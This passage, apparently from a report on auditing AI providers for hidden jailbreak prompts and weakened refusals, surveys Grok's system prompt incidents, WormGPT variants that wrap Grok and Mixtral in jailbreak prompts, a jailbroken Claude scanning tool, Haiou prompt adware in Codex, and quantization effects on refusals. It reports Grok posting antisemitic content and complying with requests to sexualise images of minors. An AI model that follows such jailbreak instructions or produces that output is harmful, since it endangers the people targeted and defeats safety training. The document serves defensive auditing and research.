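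- On 26 March it began deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated the deletion on every turn. Claude kept working without remembering why it had made its earlier choices, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. It removed the line on 20 April.

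The system prompt line is the most interesting for an auditor because an instruction about length, not meant to change the model's abilities, made it slightly worse at programming. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without finding any harm. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

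The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Willison (2026) concluded that the faults lay not in the models but in the harness, the software that manages the conversation and the tools around the model. Anyone who investigated the complaints by testing the API would have found nothing wrong. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain, though the company had announced the change in reasoning effort in a message inside the product.

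### One open-weight model on many hosts

Each host of an open-weight model sets up its own serving stack, so customers can compare results across hosts. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and within days its employee Romain Huet confirmed that correctness could vary a bit between hosts (Zhu Liang, 2025). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis then tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, 32 times on each host with the 30-problem 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The table shows each host's median score, taken from the charts reproduced in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025).

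| Host | First results | Results on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

Azure's score rose from 24 correct answers to 28 after Microsoft fixed the reasoning-effort fault. Nobody had publicly explained Amazon's lower score when Willison wrote. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon also trailed the best hosts by 6.3 points on a science benchmark and 4.9 points on an instruction-following benchmark, but that later scores were higher.

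CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and claims that they keep the accuracy of the originals. Its version of gpt-oss-120b scored a median of 11 out of 30 problems, which makes that claim hard to believe for this model. The company discloses the compression, but a reseller that sent requests to such a host could still list the model as gpt-oss-120b, and its customers would have no easy way to tell.

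Hosts of other models also differ. In figures Durner cites, the least faithful host of Kimi K2 scored 38 points below a perfect match for similarity to the official API, and the least faithful host of DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus scored 19 points below. Kimi tested several hosts after noticing a large gap on one benchmark and found that such gaps were widespread. It now publishes a longer set of six checks. The first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, and the others cover reading text in images, solving visual problems, giving long answers to mathematics problems, calling tools and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a customer is unlikely to run it often.

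None of these cases confirms that a host secretly quantized a model. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B's answers on two commercial hosts differed clearly from those of their reference model, but their test can't show whether quantization was the cause. A rival test found a difference on a third host, but that difference came mostly from a missing space at the start of each answer.

A single answer may not show that a model has been quantized. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 8-bit copies. The copies assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text, but in one test without random sampling, only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original's word for word. Different wording is therefore not a sign of lower quality. Kimi uses a mathematics exam with very long answers to detect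 quantization damage that shorter benchmarks miss.

### Whether a fault weakens refusals

A host that passes all six of Moonshot's checks may still serve a model that refuses less often than the original, because none of the checks measures refusals. Anthropic's two postmortems also cover quality and report no refusal rates. The evidence on refusals comes from separate experiments, mostly on small open-weight models.

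A wrong temperature can raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on the requests in the test. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 97% chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal and a 3% chance of beginning to comply. The chance of compliance rises to 9% at a temperature of 1.5 and falls to 0.1% at 0.5. But if the model refuses a request only 40% of the time, lowering the temperature makes compliance more likely, and at zero the model always complies. In practice, high temperatures seem to be the main danger. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2024), who got substantially more harmful answers from safety-trained models just by varying settings such as temperature.

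Template faults don't have a consistent effect either. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), using the proper chat template made one Llama model comply with fewer harmful requests and a Qwen model comply with more. A template can also contain safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues used a safety-oriented template and system prompt to raise refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%. A host that replaced both with default versions would lose that benefit.

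A third group of faults changes the model's numerical values. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that quantization, random noise or failing hardware may each be enough to weaken safety training. Attackers can also tamper with the hardware to make chatbots give dangerous answers, according to research described in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

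Researchers have studied quantization most closely. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues showed that a malicious developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after someone quantizes it. Later studies examined what happens when a host quantizes an untampered model just to save money.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion weights in a range of quantized versions. Nine versions would have passed a quality check, scoring no more than 2 points below the original, even though their refusal rates had fallen by at least 10 points. The quality score was BERTScore, which measures how similar a model's answers are to reference answers. Seven of the nine, shown in the table, used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values.

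| Model | Method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A 68-point fall in refusal rate could easily be mistaken for a hidden jailbreak, even if the host had only reduced the model's precision to save memory. Low precision alone doesn't explain the falls. When a language model judged the answers, the refusal rates of the six models changed by less than 3 points in Q4_K_M, another popular format with roughly 4 bits per weight. Under the same judge, they changed by up to 57 points in AWQ and 51 in GPTQ.

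Kaya found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. He ran 400 jailbreak prompts on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and on their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the prompts at full precision and 35% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop didn't come from better judgement. In a second test, he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, taken from a copy of the same model altered to stop it refusing, and let the model continue. The 4-bit Llama behaved like the original, but the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content in 24% of cases, up from 18% at full precision. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

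Kaya also added random errors, as large as the rounding errors, to the weights of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and on average the refusal rates barely changed. When he reversed the sign of the real rounding errors, the estimated effect also reversed, though less clearly. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, which differs from one quantized copy to another. A quality check can miss it completely. With the rounding errors halved, Llama's predictions of ordinary text were almost identical to the original's, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 6 points.

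The two studies seem to contradict each other on Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused 21 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied 5 points less often. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and each made his own copy. Kaya's finding about error patterns would allow both results to be right. It also means nobody can look up the effect of "4-bit quantization" on a model's refusals, so someone has to test the copy the host is running. Neither study tested the much larger models behind most commercial products, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to them.

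Kadadekar's 8-bit versions changed refusal rates by at most 2.6 points, and none of Kaya's changed a rate significantly after he corrected for the number of tests. In the test with the prewritten opening, the answers to between 3% and 10% of Kaya's prompts still changed from harmless to harmful or the reverse at 8 bits, but these changes roughly cancelled out. An auditor who finds requests that a model used to refuse and now answers should therefore also count the requests that it used to answer and now refuses.

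## Reported cases of altered or jailbreaking system prompts

Much of what the public knows about altered system prompts comes from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on his social network, X. People can use Grok privately, like its competitors, but it also has an account on X that replies publicly to anyone who tags it. If the account behaves oddly, people can see and compare its replies within minutes. This happened after changes to Grok's instructions in February, May and July 2025. xAI gave an explanation each time, but outsiders could confirm only parts of it.

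### An instruction to ignore sources, February 2025

In early 2025, Grok named Elon Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X, but its answers later softened. VentureBeat reported that a user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of Grok 3's internal instructions. The instructions included a line telling the model to ignore any source that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

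xAI admitted that the line was real. By 23 February, The Decoder (2025) reports, the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin had confirmed the change and said that xAI had reversed it once users reported it. He blamed an employee who had made the edit without asking anyone, in the belief that it would help. In Fortune (2025), he adds that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk wasn't involved. Outsiders have only his word for who made the edit and why. It is also unclear how long the line had been in the prompt before users found it.

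xAI has said that it deliberately leaves Grok's prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of the model. But the February prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions. Babuschkin said this was only meant to stop the text from turning up in answers by accident.

The line restricted the evidence Grok could use and didn't remove any safeguards. It wasn't very reliable, since Walls still got Grok to insult both men. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the answers stayed cautious even after xAI removed the line, and in tests that April Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but Grok's answers also depend on its search results, so a change in those could have had a similar effect.

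### "White genocide" in unrelated replies, May 2025

Someone changed the prompt of Grok's account on X on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, the account kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. It did this even when people asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or about a wrestling match or a picture of a dog. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then started discussing the farmers. When users complained that this was off topic, Grok apologized and then wrote more about South Africa.

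New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day. Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently, and CNBC got similar replies in its own tests, so there is little doubt about what Grok did. X later appeared to delete many of the replies.

xAI published its explanation on Thursday, a day after the change. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company also says that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI named nobody. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

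An edited prompt would explain the behaviour well. The account began repeatedly bringing up one subject almost overnight and stopped just as quickly, which fits a changed instruction better than new training or a faulty server. But no reliable copy of the altered text has been published. Grok generated a version that circulated on X, but its replies were contradictory about whether it had such instructions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly mocked xAI over the behaviour. Many people suspected a political motive because Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claims about South Africa, but that doesn't establish who made the edit.

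On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying numbers could have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the same edit, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The link is uncertain because The Decoder relied on Grok's own version of the prompt. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

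xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change
- add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without a review
- set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours, in case automated systems missed them

The publication promise put xAI ahead of most competitors. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered no transparency about the system prompts of their leading models. Meta and DeepSeek, which publish model weights, didn't disclose the prompts used in their own hosted services. xAI's promises faced their first serious test that month.

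### Antisemitic output after an update, July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the holiday weekend. The additions instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased.

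By Tuesday 8 July the account was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. An NPR report published by Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, describes how Grok singled out a Jewish surname, used a string of stereotypes to explain why, and named Hitler as the man to deal with the supposed problem. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

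xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on Tuesday. The account stopped posting text, then images, while private chats with Grok continued to work. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company says it has acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

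NPR traced the behaviour to the weekend's new instructions, but xAI gave a different cause when it apologised some days later. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code that fed into Grok's X account unexpectedly introduced deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. These changed how Grok interpreted X users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI said the update made Grok refer to existing posts even when they contained extremist views, and so amplify them. The code was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed it, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt.

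The timing fits xAI's explanation, since 16 hours from Monday at 11 p.m. is Tuesday at 3 p.m., roughly when the account stopped posting, but it also fits NPR's. The worst posts came after both changes, and xAI undid both on the same day, so outsiders can't separate their effects, and both may have contributed. Separating them would have required running the same model with each set of instructions on its own, which only xAI could do.

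Musk gave two more explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so was open to manipulation. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he complained that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. A permissive instruction can have a worse effect on a model already inclined to produce such material, but the model alone doesn't explain why the trouble started that week.

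Some of the old wording that xAI blamed told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people. Willison found that this text didn't appear anywhere in the history of the prompts that xAI had published on GitHub, so anyone checking Grok's instructions there would have missed it. He called the company's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and suggested that the page update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new one. The promised monitoring didn't prevent the faulty update from running for most of a day.

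The July case comes closest of the three to a jailbreak by the provider. Chatbots normally refuse to call for genocide, but Grok publicly called for it after the changes. However, nobody measured Grok's refusal rate before and after. The published line was a conditional instruction about politically controversial claims, and there is no evidence that xAI wrote it to produce hate speech.

### Later changes to Grok

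xAI edited the prompt again within a week. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it, apparently reasoning that, as xAI's product, it should agree with him. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and repeated the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had acknowledged these problems and changed the prompt by 15 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This time, xAI itself pointed to the change, and Willison could link to the edit on GitHub, which included a line asking for independent analysis.

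xAI was less open about some of Grok's characters. 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several personas, including a romantic companion, a doctor and a therapist. Another persona was a conspiracy theorist whose prompt told the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controlled the world. These prompts were part of the product's design, and xAI evidently meant users to enjoy the characters without reading the instructions behind them. An auditor who found Grok endorsing conspiracy theories would need to know which persona was switched on.

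In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok complied when users on X asked it to undress people in photographs, including minors. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children" (2026) describes an image of two girls in sexualised clothing that Grok posted on 28 December. The apology came from Grok's account, and xAI didn't immediately respond to the newspaper.

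xAI's published safety rules for Grok prohibited help with requests that clearly aimed at sexual abuse material. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reports that the rules also told the model to "assume good intent" and not to take words like "teenage" or "girl" as proof that someone was underage. xAI had last updated the rules about two months earlier. The lenient wording may have made Grok more willing to comply, but nobody has tested the image tool with and without it. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state sued Musk and his companies in December 2026 over sexual images of real children, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and they don't concern a prompt change.

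In August 2026 Grok posted false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination, but this time xAI hadn't changed anything. *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (International Business Times UK) explains that users had put the statements in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat them. Someone who saw only the replies could have mistaken this for another unauthorised edit. In October Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would use competitors' models, including Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*), so a future change in its refusals might come from routing between models rather than from a prompt. The 2026 news coverage doesn't seem to include another prompt change that xAI called unauthorised.

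### Mainstream models sold as unrestricted

The clearest examples of jailbreaking system prompts come from criminals who advertise them. The original WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 as a chatbot without restrictions, for roughly €60 to €100 a month. Its developers had built it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They shut it down that August, after a journalist identified the man behind it, but other sellers kept using the name.

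Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two successors to WormGPT for the security company Cato Networks. A seller called "xzin0vich", whose channel on the messaging app Telegram had about 7,500 members, advertised the first in October 2024. Another seller, "keanu", advertised the second in February 2025. Simonovich got access to both bots through Telegram and asked each for a phishing email and a program to steal passwords from a Windows computer, and both complied. CyberScoop reports that he found them largely uncensored, as advertised.

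He then got the bots to reveal their instructions. Keanu's bot identified its model as Grok, and its system prompt gave it a character and told it to bypass Grok's safeguards. Simonovich concluded that the seller was paying for xAI's API and adding a jailbreak to every conversation. A few days later the bot had a different prompt, meant to stop it from disclosing its instructions, but it still disclosed them.

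The prompt of xzin0vich's bot mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The bot also gave technical details that matched Mixtral, such as the number of specialised sub-networks it used for each token. Simonovich was therefore highly confident that the bot ran on Mixtral, and thought the seller had probably fine-tuned it too. The technical details are weak evidence, because Mixtral's design is public and another model could have learned it in training. The name in the prompt is better evidence, though a seller could put a false name there. If the seller did fine-tune the model, the prompt may not fully explain the bot's answers.

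The sellers, not xAI or Mistral, wrote these prompts. Their customers were paying for a model that wouldn't refuse, but the sellers hid where the model came from. xAI could have noticed keanu's bot in its own traffic, but if xzin0vich ran Mixtral on rented machines, Mistral had no traffic to check. Keanu's bot predates Grok 4, which resisted nearly all such jailbreaks in xAI's own tests, so the same prompt might fail today.

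OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) classifies the WormGPT variants as an incident, which has caused harm, rather than a hazard, which could cause harm. The classification is based on news articles, not on the OECD's own tests. The articles show that the bots were on sale and could write phishing emails, but not how many people those emails deceived.

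Similar products are still appearing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by Cato on a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim, who posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude on a forum on 31 March 2026. By 21 June he was offering a tool that scanned websites for weaknesses and had the jailbreaks built in. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious findings and an open-weight model, GLM-5, to write reports. Trim said he had bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4 and that the tool could scan a site in under ten minutes. Since he was trying to attract customers, his claims aren't good evidence of how often Claude complied.

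Little of the evidence on these products measures how well they work. A useful comparison would send each harmful request many times to both the resold bot and the plain model, then count the refusals. A few successful requests show that a bot can comply, but the plain model might have answered some of them too.

### An advertisement inside a coding agent

Someone other than the provider can also change an AI product's instructions on the user's own computer. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent in which a model reads and edits files and runs commands, takes standing instructions from configuration files. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, November 2026) describes a bundle called Haiou that alters these instructions. Drimel works for Check Point Research, part of a security company.

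Haiou is designed to jailbreak Codex, but the researchers found that it also adds an advertisement to the agent's global instructions. When a user greets Codex, it promotes a particular AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to models. The instruction stays in place for later conversations. Check Point calls the technique "prompt adware".

People who install Haiou presumably want the jailbreak but may not expect the advertisement. The same mechanism could also make less visible changes, such as steering the agent's technical advice towards a product. Check Point warns that a malicious version might steal confidential data, but it saw no theft by Haiou and has no evidence that the advertised gateway is malicious. Its published summary gives no success rate for the jailbreak. The developer had apparently also experimented with Anthropic's Claude Code, which recognised the attempt in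 Check Point's tests and declined to follow the inserted instruction.

A user of Haiou could see altered answers even while OpenAI's servers are working correctly. An auditor who tested Codex on a clean machine would not find the alteration, so they would need to check the configuration files on the affected machine. In El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial*, Check Point advises companies to review the prompts and settings their agents use and to monitor these files for changes.

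### WhatsApp's list of things not to say

Hidden instructions can also make a chatbot less forthcoming. In October 2026 the privacy company Redact found instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of the app's help pages. They didn't appear on the screen, but anyone could read them in the page source. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* reports that Redact began checking 545 pages on 8 October and found 102 blocks of instructions on 80 of them.

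A section headed "What not to say" told the chatbot, on the page about deleting an account, not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. Yet WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells users they may complain to a regulator. If a user mentioned lawyers or legal action, the chatbot was told not to discuss data protection laws, even if the user had brought them up. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) lists European, Brazilian and Californian laws among those it had to avoid.

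Much of the text was harmless, such as instructions for the chatbot to send people to the right support page or avoid mentioning unreleased features. Some was protective, like an instruction not to suggest that a child give a false age.

WhatsApp's owner, Meta, confirmed that the text was meant for the chatbot and blamed a technical error for its exposure. A spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company wanted its support chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. That is a fair reason for not interpreting contracts, but a much weaker one for not telling someone which public office handles complaints.

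The evidence is unusually good because it doesn't depend on a chatbot's description of itself. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in Wired, says that journalists found the instructions in archived copies of the pages from 9 October. Meta removed the text by 18 October, after Wired asked about it. Breckman didn't say how long it had been exposed. The pages also don't show how closely the chatbot followed its instructions, since Redact documented the rules rather than real conversations. It is unclear whether the text reached the model as a system prompt or along with the help article.

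If the chatbot obeyed these instructions, it would have refused or evaded more often on a narrow set of subjects. Nothing in them would help a user obtain dangerous material, so a test that checks only for falling refusal rates on dangerous requests would miss this kind of change.

### Who changed what

None of these cases shows a mainstream developer or hosting company secretly adding a classic jailbreak prompt. In the table, "intended" means intended by whoever made the change, who may have acted without the company's approval.

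| Case | Who made the change | Intended? | Disclosed at the time? | Weakened refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An xAI employee, according to xAI | Yes, but xAI says without approval | Not announced, though users could extract it | No, it suppressed sources |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | Unknown, probably someone inside xAI | Yes, but xAI says without approval | No | No, it inserted a subject |
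| Grok, July 2025, new line | xAI | Yes | Yes, on GitHub | Probably, for hateful content |
| Grok, July 2025, old instructions | xAI | No, according to xAI | No | Probably, for hateful content |
| Grok 4, 15 July 2025 | xAI | Yes | Yes, on GitHub | No |
| Grok's personas | xAI | Yes | No, the website exposed them | Unclear |
| Grok's "good intent" rules | xAI | Yes | Yes, on GitHub | Possibly |
| Grok, August 2026 | Users of X, without changing the system prompt | Yes | No | It repeated abusive text |
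| Two WormGPT variants | The sellers | Yes | The lack of limits, but not the model or the prompt | Yes, perhaps with fine-tuning in one |
| Trim's scanning tool | The seller | Yes | Yes, in his advertising | The seller says so |
| Haiou | The bundle's developer | Yes | The jailbreak probably, the advertisement apparently not | It was meant to, but the success rate is unknown |
| WhatsApp's assistant | Meta | Yes | No, an error exposed it | No, it added restrictions |

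Of the cases at large companies, the two in the July rows are closest to the classic case. However, one of the changes was public, and the other was an accident if xAI's account is right. The WormGPT variants did use jailbreak prompts, but small criminal businesses sold them to customers who wanted jailbroken models.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no mainstream host has done it. Outsiders found out about the altered prompts above because the answers were bizarre, the prompt text was readable, or the seller advertised it. A prompt that affected only dangerous requests would not cause strange replies to ordinary questions. Most users would never send a dangerous request, and those who got an answer to one would have little reason to report it.

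## Planning the audit and measuring refusals

The most direct test for a hidden jailbreak prompt is to send a fixed set of requests that the model normally declines, grade each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and compare the refusal rate with that of a trusted version. The auditor should write down the whole plan, including the requests and cut-offs, before sending anything, because people who choose these after seeing the answers can nearly always find something suspicious.

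### The product and the comparison

Results from testing an API don't reliably carry over to the app, though the API is much easier to test because a script can send it hundreds of requests in a few minutes. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' apps and through their APIs. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The study also ran the API requests with system prompts that had circulated online, which changed some answers but didn't reliably close the gap. An auditor therefore can't recreate an app by pasting its leaked prompt into an API.

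Refusals also differ across settings. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the API for the same model, with and without web search. The model often refused a prompt in one setting and answered it in another, so an auditor concerned about an app has to test the app itself.

The next decision is what to compare the product with.

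| Comparison | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The auditor controls every setting and can find problems that were there from the start | Only works for open-weight models, and an app's legitimate system prompt has to be known |
| Baseline from the same endpoint | Works for closed models and for apps | Someone must have recorded it before the change |
| Another host, or the developer's own API | Available at once | Honest hosts also differ from one another |
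| Published refusal rates | Cost nothing | The developer used other requests, another grader and perhaps other filters |

For an endpoint that claims to serve a plain open-weight model, a reference model is the best comparison, and it also allows more sensitive tests on the full distribution of answers. For most other products, the auditor needs a baseline and should save the complete answers, not just the grades, so that one grader can later mark both the baseline and the new answers. An auditor who has no baseline and is checking a reseller of a closed model can buy the same model directly from its developer. When several hosts are available, Leshin and colleagues compare each host's answers with the pooled answers of all the others, so the result depends less on any single host.

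An auditor who compares a new refusal rate with a published one can detect only very large changes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two language models grade the same 35,005 answers from two small models. One grader counted 87% as refusals and the other 80%. Using a different grader could therefore produce a seven-point gap even if the product hadn't changed.

### Choosing the requests

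Public benchmarks are a convenient source of requests that models normally decline. Some have become too easy to be useful for ranking models, but this helps an auditor, because a high starting refusal rate leaves plenty of room for a drop. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and found that the average model passed between 92% and 94% of the items on three of them.

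The fourth set, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. It mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The researchers could predict each model's results much better with a separate score for each type than with a single overall score. A single score therefore doesn't fully describe a model's tendency to refuse, and the auditor should compare refusal rates by subject as well as overall. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which did not comply with 95% of the prompts about violent crime but only 47% of those asking for specialised advice.

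The requests should be harmless even if the model answers them. If the product has a jailbreak, the auditor will end up storing the model's compliant answers, and these should not include working instructions for a weapon. The provider may also suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests.

Models also decline many requests that would do little damage, so an auditor can use those to measure refusals. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or wrongly applied, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75% of the time, including when an answer required no dangerous knowledge. The researchers flagged the requests that did require it, so an auditor can leave those out. They also worded requests as "How do I...?" rather than "Would this work?", because a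 model can answer the second without helping or refusing.

A harmless test set doesn't directly measure refusals of the most dangerous requests. A broad jailbreak will probably affect refusals of both kinds of request, but a narrow one may not. An auditor who has to test a dangerous subject can set a low limit on answer length, since the first sentence or two usually shows whether the model is complying. However, the auditor will misclassify answers that begin with a refusal and comply after the cutoff.

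If a model already declines 95% of the requests, its refusal rate can hardly rise, so the auditor should add borderline requests, which look dangerous but are harmless. XSTest, a set of 250 such prompts, includes a question about Harry Potter's criminal record. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a newer set of 580 prompts, which also contains unsafe prompts of each type for comparison. If refusals of borderline requests rise, the provider may have added a filter or a stricter system prompt.

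The most useful borderline requests are those the trusted version refuses about half the time. Suppose a hidden prompt multiplies the odds of compliance by five. A refusal rate of 95% then falls to 79%, and a rate of 50% falls to 17%. Detecting the first fall takes 70 requests per side by the formula below, and detecting the second takes 31.

The set also needs some ordinary questions, because the recipe app's assistant may decline anything that isn't about cooking. If it won't name the capital of France, its refusal of a dangerous request isn't evidence that its safety training works. At the other extreme, *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology prompts, has a control group of 15 requests that a well-trained model should refuse at least 95% of the time. An auditor can make a milder control group from requests that the trusted version refused every time in a trial run.

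Developers may have trained on public prompts, and a dishonest provider may recognise them and handle them differently, a risk that Zhu and colleagues also raise. The auditor should therefore write some new requests and keep them private.

### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade answers is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but this now works badly. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 included an apology, compared with 4% or fewer for those released by early 2026. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on a sample of 200 answers. The list caught only 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 106 answers. At these error rates, a fall in the true refusal rate from 95% to 70% would be measured as a fall from 54% to 41%.

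Language models are better graders. A grader trained for the purpose agreed with the human labels on 90% of the same 200 answers, about as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other (90.5%). Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which matched the human labels on 95 of 100 answers when sorting them into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They told it to grade the help each answer gave and ignore any stated refusal or agreement, because models sometimes state a refusal and then help anyway.

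Much of the difficulty in measuring refusals comes from partial answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators disagreed mostly over cases of partial compliance. How these answers are graded can change the results considerably. Larsen asked four small models each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, at several temperatures, and on average 24.9% of the requests got more than one grade. That share fell to 17.8% when he counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. An auditor should choose one of these two rules in advance and also report the result under the other.

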